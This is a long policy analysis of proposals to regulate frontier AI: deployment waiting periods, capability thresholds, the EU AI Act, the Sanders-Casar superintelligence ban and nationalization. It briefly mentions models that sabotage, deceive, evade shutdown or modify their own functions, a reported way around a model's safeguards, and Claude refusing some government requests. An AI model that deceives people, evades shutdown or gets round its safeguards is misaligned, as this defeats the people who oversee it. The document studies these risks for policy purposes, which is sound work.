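Research continues during the wait, because the company's people can keep working and can use the best model that has already completed its wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to a mathematical model of AI progress made by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the waits add up over several generations of models, but much shorter than their sum because the older model is only slightly worse at research than the new one.

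Lifland gives similar figures. On the generous assumption that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. But even without a model, it is plausible that holding back only the newest tool would slow progress very little if last quarter's tool is nearly as good.

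Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model achieves even less by this measure. Lifland's group estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he suspects the estimate is slightly low. But a delay can be useful even if it hardly changes when a capability arrives. Anthropic used this one to free staff for security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

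A statute would need more detail than Amodei's sentence provides. It would have to define when the wait begins and what counts as a new model, since developers save and test many versions during training. annawang (2026) suggests one set of answers in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights of a saved version, and may use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The required wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule would apply once any version of the model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each version were compared only with the one just before it, a developer could escape the rule by advancing in many small steps.

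Under annawang's scheme, the developer may keep training the same model during the wait. Banning that training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and their researchers would still develop better methods to use as soon as training resumed. An auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model already at large. Amodei also expects narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Those exceptions would need close oversight, because using a model to research better ways to monitor another model may also produce findings that help improve the monitored model.

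### Pacing by thresholds

The fifth element would slow companies the most, if it worked. A qualified agency (Amodei names CAISI, the federal testing centre) would set safety and security requirements for each of a series of capability thresholds. It would block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold before its developer had met the requirements. For instance, the agency might decide that no company may train a model able to carry out a month's research unaided until the company's monitoring catches nearly every attempt at sabotage in tests. Officials would only have to show that the requirements had not been met, and not, as with the ordinary power to block, that a particular model was about to cause harm.

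According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. The AI Futures Project prefers the caps. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so a system that judges models case by case will fail. Companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). If the researchers are right about the science, the fifth element fails because, without proof either way, a cautious regulator would block nearly everything and a compliant one would approve nearly everything.

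Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes the essay but distrusts Anthropic. By his account, the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October, which would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. That is close to the opposite of the fifth element. Bullock reports that people at Anthropic call the bill a mistake, but he does not find that explanation plausible. Amodei has promised that passing as much of his five points as possible will be one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

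### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI had offered Congress a different design on 2 June, in its blueprint "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces the blueprint's provisions and examines what implementing each would require. OpenAI says in the blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Large developers would assess severe risks, including progress towards recursive self-improvement, and publish their safety frameworks. They would hire an independent auditor every year, and CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release.

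However, CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. A bad result would still warn the public and could count against the company in court. OpenAI says it wants no blanket exemption from liability for severe harm, but Khan notes that the blueprint does not develop this principle or define the "severe risk" on which several provisions depend.

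OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about the states. OpenAI wants what it calls "reverse federalism," in which Congress would copy the main features of the laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then bar the states from regulating the same frontier risks. Khan worries that the old rules could be gone before the new ones work. Congress can override state laws with a sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring recursive self-improvement and loss of control. A federal minimum of the kind Amodei wants would avoid that gap, but companies would have to comply with several sets of rules.

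In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. The draft has no legal force. Bipartisan sponsorship matters for any such bill, but the drafters still have to settle whether federal testers can stop a model and whether state laws stay in force, the two points on which the companies differ.

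Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's new proposal for limits on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared. Amodei would let capability rise as fast as safety allows, but Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with proof that people can still monitor what the model does.

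To locate the thresholds, they propose perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N words and the model gave the word that actually came in position i a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every actual word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and one that gave each a probability of one in five would score 5, which is better. The measure is appealing because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive.

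The metric has serious gaps as a legal standard. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, introduced the idea in an essay of 22 November. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Amodei still welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

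The larger gap is that Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but give governments no specific role in that decision. They do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more definite about enforcement. It suggested capping the yearly growth of frontier capability and creating an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

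### The European Union's rules

The closest binding regime already in force is the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

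Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties, unless they pose systemic risk. For all models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties that resemble parts of Amodei's list. The provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet the obligations.

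The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

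A provider does not need the Commission's permission to begin training a model or to put it on the market, so the Act provides for supervision after the fact, not licensing. The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. However, its preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether the Act covers a research model that never leaves the company. The Act sets no waiting period and no limit on using one model to build the next.

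Enforcement has had little time to develop. The Hugging Face attack took place three weeks before the Commission's powers began. Unlike Amodei's proposal, the rules also don't place anyone independent inside a developer.

### Slowing down or stopping

Some critics think this is too little. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI says nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reported. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence outright. Lifland supports most of Amodei's list but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view a slowdown in the United States alone cannot provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international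 deal. If China insisted on racing, he would resume work, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's speed limit, a 60-day wait, would add only four months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, adding a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. An agency with the power to extend the wait could make it that long. Without such an agency, most of Amodei's year or two would have to come from the capability thresholds, which depend on measurements that nobody yet knows how to make well.

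Amodei says a full stop would be "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, the technology promises great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop. The first reason is an argument against a pause by one country or one company, but not against a pause that China also joined. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If he would not, his case against stopping rests on the benefits and on his confidence that AI can be made safe, and thezvi thinks the essay doesn't explain where that confidence comes from.

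## The case for a pause and a ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a ban think that nobody should build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, until there are much better grounds for trusting it. Some would never allow it. Supporters also want work on advanced AI to stop now, until a public body can judge it. Amodei's speed limit would instead let companies keep developing more capable systems, but more slowly. In a press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Senator Bernie Sanders compares merely slowing down to easing off the accelerator while heading for a cliff, when the driver should "hit the brakes".

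### Reasons for prohibition

Several people who work at AI companies support Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Unlike Scholz's argument, Cerón Uribe's doesn't require catastrophe to be likely, but it does assume that a few companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives.

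*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also argues from a modest probability. It starts from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which holds that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. But it proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and few benefits could justify the risk if waiting would avoid it. However, nobody can check the 10% judgment against past cases, and waiting lowers the risk only if researchers use the time to learn how to control such systems, or if governments decide never to build them.

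Supporters disagree about what should end a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. A later Congress could repeal it, so in practice a permanent ban would mean that people who want to build superintelligence have to persuade lawmakers first.

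The sponsors also cite the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claims that none has taken "meaningful steps" to keep that pledge. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training by the time the release came out on 3 September, though it set the terms itself. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

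Some also defend a ban on grounds of sovereignty. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, one British supporter calls superintelligent AI "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". People can accept this argument without believing that AI could cause human extinction, since a government may refuse to host a power it cannot command for the same reason it would refuse to host a foreign army. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

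Pacing AI development with Amodei's capability thresholds would require an agency to make the difficult judgement of whether each new system is safe enough. A ban would spare officials that judgement for superintelligence, because no safety case could succeed. They would still have to recognise superintelligence, preferably before anyone built it, so the ban's effectiveness would depend heavily on how it defined the term.

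### What the bill would do

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban developing or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The first is a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which, according to the sponsors' release, includes overthrowing the federal government.

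The second definition matters because a system can be catastrophic without being good at everything. A model that could design and spread a deadly pathogen might meet this definition even if it were bad at unrelated tasks.

A temporary pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, would accompany the permanent ban. The EU uses the same threshold. It is about 1% of the operations needed to train today's frontier models, so the pause would cover models well below the frontier. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve.

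Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That condition gives politicians a good deal of control over how long the pause lasts. Opponents of AI development could prolong it by delaying appointments or funding, and an administration that disliked the pause could end it sooner by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

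The department would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting round a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. After the pause, the department would run a full licensing system. A company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

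The bill also targets what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar says the bill is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, with no human input.

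People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that these penalties would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who violate the law recklessly. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), which covers the version announced on 3 September, describes this as forced dissolution and a permanent end to the company's business. Tom's Guide, writing after the bill's introduction, describes a loss of authorization to operate and the forfeiture of intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. The difference matters for a company like Google, which could keep running its search engine if it lost only its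 permission to build advanced AI, but not if it were dissolved.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to it for that reason.

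Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called for a federal AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called on Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

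### A test case: fine-tuning

Suppose a company has a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and wants to make it better at reading contracts. It would fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This takes 10^22 operations, or 0.02% of the original amount.

Whether the pause forbids this fine-tuning depends on whether the threshold applies to the new training or to the whole system. The new training alone is a thousand times too small to reach it. But the summary of the bill defines advanced AI as *systems* trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the fine-tuned model would still be such a system. The question would then be whether fine-tuning counts as "development", which neither the sponsors' short summary nor their press release settles. It plausibly does, since the company would be changing the model's parameters to give it new abilities.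 Because the penalty for recklessness is prison, a careful lawyer would advise the company to wait.

| What the company wants to do | During the pause | Once the department is running |
|---|---|---|
| Keep selling the unaltered model | Probably allowed | Needs a charter |
| Fine-tune the model | Forbidden if fine-tuning counts as development | Needs a charter and a plan submitted beforehand |
| Release the fine-tuned version | Forbidden if fine-tuning counts as development | Also needs the department's final approval |
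| Fine-tune a smaller model, below 10^25 operations in total | Allowed | Allowed without a charter |

These answers assume the model is not superintelligent and has none of the precursor characteristics. The first entry under the pause is marked "probably" because the sponsors speak of pausing development, and Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. The company could also get some of what it wants without training, by giving the existing model better instructions or connecting it to a library of contracts.

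Once the department was running, it could inspect the fine-tuned model and, if it found a dangerous capability, refuse approval or order changes. It would have to decide whether each small adjustment needed a new plan. Companies may fine-tune the same model many times, so fully reviewing every adjustment would require an unmanageable number of contract readers. But if the department exempted small adjustments, a developer could add a dangerous ability in small steps.

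A worse problem is that the pause could prevent the company from fixing a dangerous model already in use. Suppose the company discovers that its model will help people break into computers. Further training is a common way to make a model refuse such requests, but the pause would forbid it if fine-tuning counts as development. The department meant to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities would not yet be operating. An exemption for safety repairs would solve this, though officials would need a way to tell repairs from improvements.

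### Would the definition cover existing models?

The sponsors first defined superintelligence very broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, and the model matched people across most mental work, the definition covered a product that OpenAI was already releasing.

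By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed it. Their release no longer mentions systems that merely match people or that someone could easily modify, and "a broad range" has become "most domains". The second definition now refers to "overthrowing" the US government rather than "overthrowing or undermining" it. This change matters because a chatbot that spread effective propaganda might undermine a government without being able to overthrow one.

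The new wording still does not specify which humans a system must exceed. A current frontier model can program and translate better than most adults, who can do neither. It seems less capable when compared with specialists, or when it has to choose which research goals are worth pursuing. It is also unclear how to count domains. A model that does well in written examinations may already exceed people in most domains if every academic subject counts as one, but probably does not if physical skills, long projects and managing other people count too.

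Under the second definition, officials would have to infer from smaller tasks whether a system could disempower humanity, because nobody can test this by letting it try. The answer would also depend on the world's defences, since an attack that would succeed against today's computer networks might fail once their owners had patched them.

The bill comes closest to covering existing products in its list of precursor characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), written for a libertarian readership, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban. Their release does say that AI can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Read literally, the item on the capacity to deceive humans would cover nearly every chatbot on sale, since any competent chatbot can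 play a liar when a user asks it to.

The bill's effect on those chatbots is less clear. Casar presents the precursor list as a ban, whereas Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch. Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which leaves the decision to officials. That discretion might be tolerable in a licensing rule, where a company can ask before it acts, but it is harder to defend in a criminal law, and American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids. The sponsors could fix much of the vagueness by naming the comparison group and the tests, or by making the ban apply only once the department has formally classed a system as superintelligent.

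### Where the bill stands

The bill is in committee, and neither chamber has voted on it. When the sponsors introduced it, the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

On 2 December Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a speech to the Senate. He relied mostly on experts. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited Hinton, who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20%. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Sanders allowed that AI might turn out well without any action by Congress, but said he would rather be safe than sorry.

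He also cited polls in which 81% of Americans said Congress was doing too little to regulate AI and 70% opposed data centres in their own communities. These figures show that many Americans want more regulation, but not that they support this bill. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, and those who want more regulation might be content with Amodei's version.

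Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that begins in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each Congress. In September he and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers. Democrats are about to take control, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". When they reintroduce the bill, the sponsors could also settle whether a company may fine-tune a model during the pause, and which humans a system has to outperform before it becomes illegal.

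## The case for state ownership or a single state project

Amodei's law and the Sanders-Casar ban would both leave AI companies in private hands. Some people oppose private ownership because they think a technology that could decide wars and replace much office work should answer to a government, not to shareholders. Sam Altman has wondered about this too, saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

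People use the word "nationalization" for at least four proposals, which differ in who would own the companies and who would run the research.

| Proposal | Who owns the companies afterwards | Who directs frontier research | What the present owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single government project | Perhaps the same shareholders | The government | Payment under contracts |
| Seizure | The state | The state | As little as the courts allow |
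| Public equity stake | Private shareholders and the public | Company managers, answerable to both | The shares that remain |
| Soft nationalization | The same shareholders | Company managers, under growing official control | Profits, less the cost of complying |

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether AI needed its own Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He expected the government to then gather frontier research into one national effort. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in its 2024 report.

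The best argument for such a project is security. If a model can help to design weapons or break into an enemy's networks, foreign spies will try to steal its weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing them without government help. A single project would also end the race between American developers, so it could pause to fix a fault without falling behind a domestic rival.

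These advantages would justify such a drastic change only if AI became militarily decisive quickly. The United States already gets most of its advanced weapons from private firms such as Lockheed Martin. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that the government controls these firms by being their main customer, granting or refusing security clearances, and placing officials in their plants. If military AI develops gradually, the same methods might be enough. A project founded to beat China would also still be in a race, and the government would face the pressure that companies face today.

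### Taking the companies

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take the companies from their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not hold. His best point is that the public cannot see inside the laboratories, so it cannot judge whether researchers who warn of extinction are right or merely advertising.

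Ackerman also attacks the draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms lawful. Still, the threshold is high for a company that asks the public to trust its caution.

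Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid large sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Three days later, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. Congress could decide to nationalize AI companies, but the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution is a serious obstacle to doing so for free, because it forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

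Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) make a more cautious proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both companies began as a safeguard against corporate AI, but market incentives turned them into the kind of corporation their founders had feared. A company that investors had abandoned would also be cheap to buy. So far investors have not abandoned Anthropic. According to Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, a partisan blog post against nationalization, Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 18 November at $83 each (about $81 billion in total), above the expected price range.

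Even a lawful takeover might not give the state a working laboratory. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, assumes that a sufficiently determined government can rewrite any law in its way, but argues that keeping the laboratory running afterwards would be difficult because laboratories are "fickle and temperamental beasts". A steel foundry can keep making steel under new owners as long as enough workers stay, whereas an AI laboratory depends on a small number of researchers whom the state cannot confiscate and other employers would gladly hire.

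### A public stake

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own a 50% stake in the leading AI companies. The companies would pay a tax in shares, and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would hold the shares.

The case for this plan is mostly about income. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, money that now goes to employees will go to shareholders, and a public that owns half the shares will get half of any dividends. A tax on profits would raise little from companies that still spend more than they earn, but a tax paid in shares could start at once. There may be political benefits too. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

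The idea also has support on the right. Trump has spoken of a "partnership" through which the public would profit from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* notes with disapproval that his administration has already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel that carries special veto rights. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) covered reported talks about OpenAI giving up a 5% stake. A stake that size would give the government a financial interest in the company but little say in its research. Half the votes would be enough to block many decisions, but the public would still need someone who understood the company's work to cast them.

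A large stake also gives the government a reason to regulate gently. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suggest that companies would give up shares because they expect to get back more in favourable policies, since the government would want to protect its investment. Schneier and Sanders prefer taxing the energy that AI companies use and building public AI systems to compete with private ones. Senator Sanders has an especially clear conflict of interest, because his own ban and pause would probably destroy much of the value of the shares in his fund.

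### Soft nationalization

Under soft nationalization, officials gain control of AI companies gradually, through reporting duties, security rules, contracts, board seats and limits on whom the companies can sell to, until the companies do most of what a state laboratory would do. Some people who use the term propose this process, but others only predict it.

Government control without ownership is attractive mainly because it gives the state access and security without requiring it to compensate shareholders or run a technology business. Competing companies can still try different methods, and officials can withdraw a control that turns out badly. A full takeover would be far harder. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion by 2024, and they have built their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses, so the state could not easily separate the part it wanted.

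The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the US government to proceed in three stages:

1. Officials gain visibility, through model tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. They make permission conditional, with a say over risky releases, training runs and who may use a model.
3. They integrate the companies into government operations, with classified development, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power.

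According to the journal, outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. It lists four developments that could push Washington further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock.

The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 fit this account. According to the Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about a possible way around the model's safeguards. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have improvised a decision, although nobody had settled who had the authority to make it. The main weakness of soft nationalization is that it can grow this way, from one emergency to the next, without Congress ever voting on how far it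 should go.

### Centralizing development without buying a company

The government might be able to create a single project without owning any of the companies in it. The Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Bostrom describes its best-known tool, the rated order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other business. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the Act's powers over contracts and supplies might work together:

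1. The president decides that AI contracts are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense".
2. The government requires chosen developers to accept those contracts and work on its project.
3. It uses the Act's power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to direct chips and data-centre capacity to the project.
4. Other developers keep their offices, staff and shares, but cannot get enough computing power for a frontier training run.

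Suppose chipmakers can supply 400,000 advanced chips in a year and a frontier training run needs 100,000. If the state project takes 350,000, the remaining 50,000 are too few for a competing run. Only the state project could then train a frontier model with new chips, even though the government had not banned anything. Companies could still use the chips they already had, so officials would also have to control existing data centres, which is a much more visible intervention.

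Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to permit this route, but notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. Advanced chips might well qualify. But the only frontier AI rules based on the Act so far were much milder. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

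Ackerman calls the Act a possible "lever of victory" for his plan, but it does not currently allow confiscation. The original Act allowed the president to requisition some kinds of property, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Under the present Act, the government can require a company to work for it and to fill its orders first, but shareholders still own the company.

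### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Anthropic's terms did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

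Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened privacy. The Pentagon objected partly because Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. After a disagreement about a sensitive operation overseas, officials also worried that the model might fail during a lawful mission.

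Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. Under the rules for rated orders, a company may decline an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its restrictions was a different product, and a court might have had to decide. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, using two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The designation is hard to reconcile with the threat to invoke the Act, because the government has to say that national defence needs a company's work in order to compel it, while the designation treats the same work as too risky to use.

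Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the supply chain risk designation made under a military procurement law. That law mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

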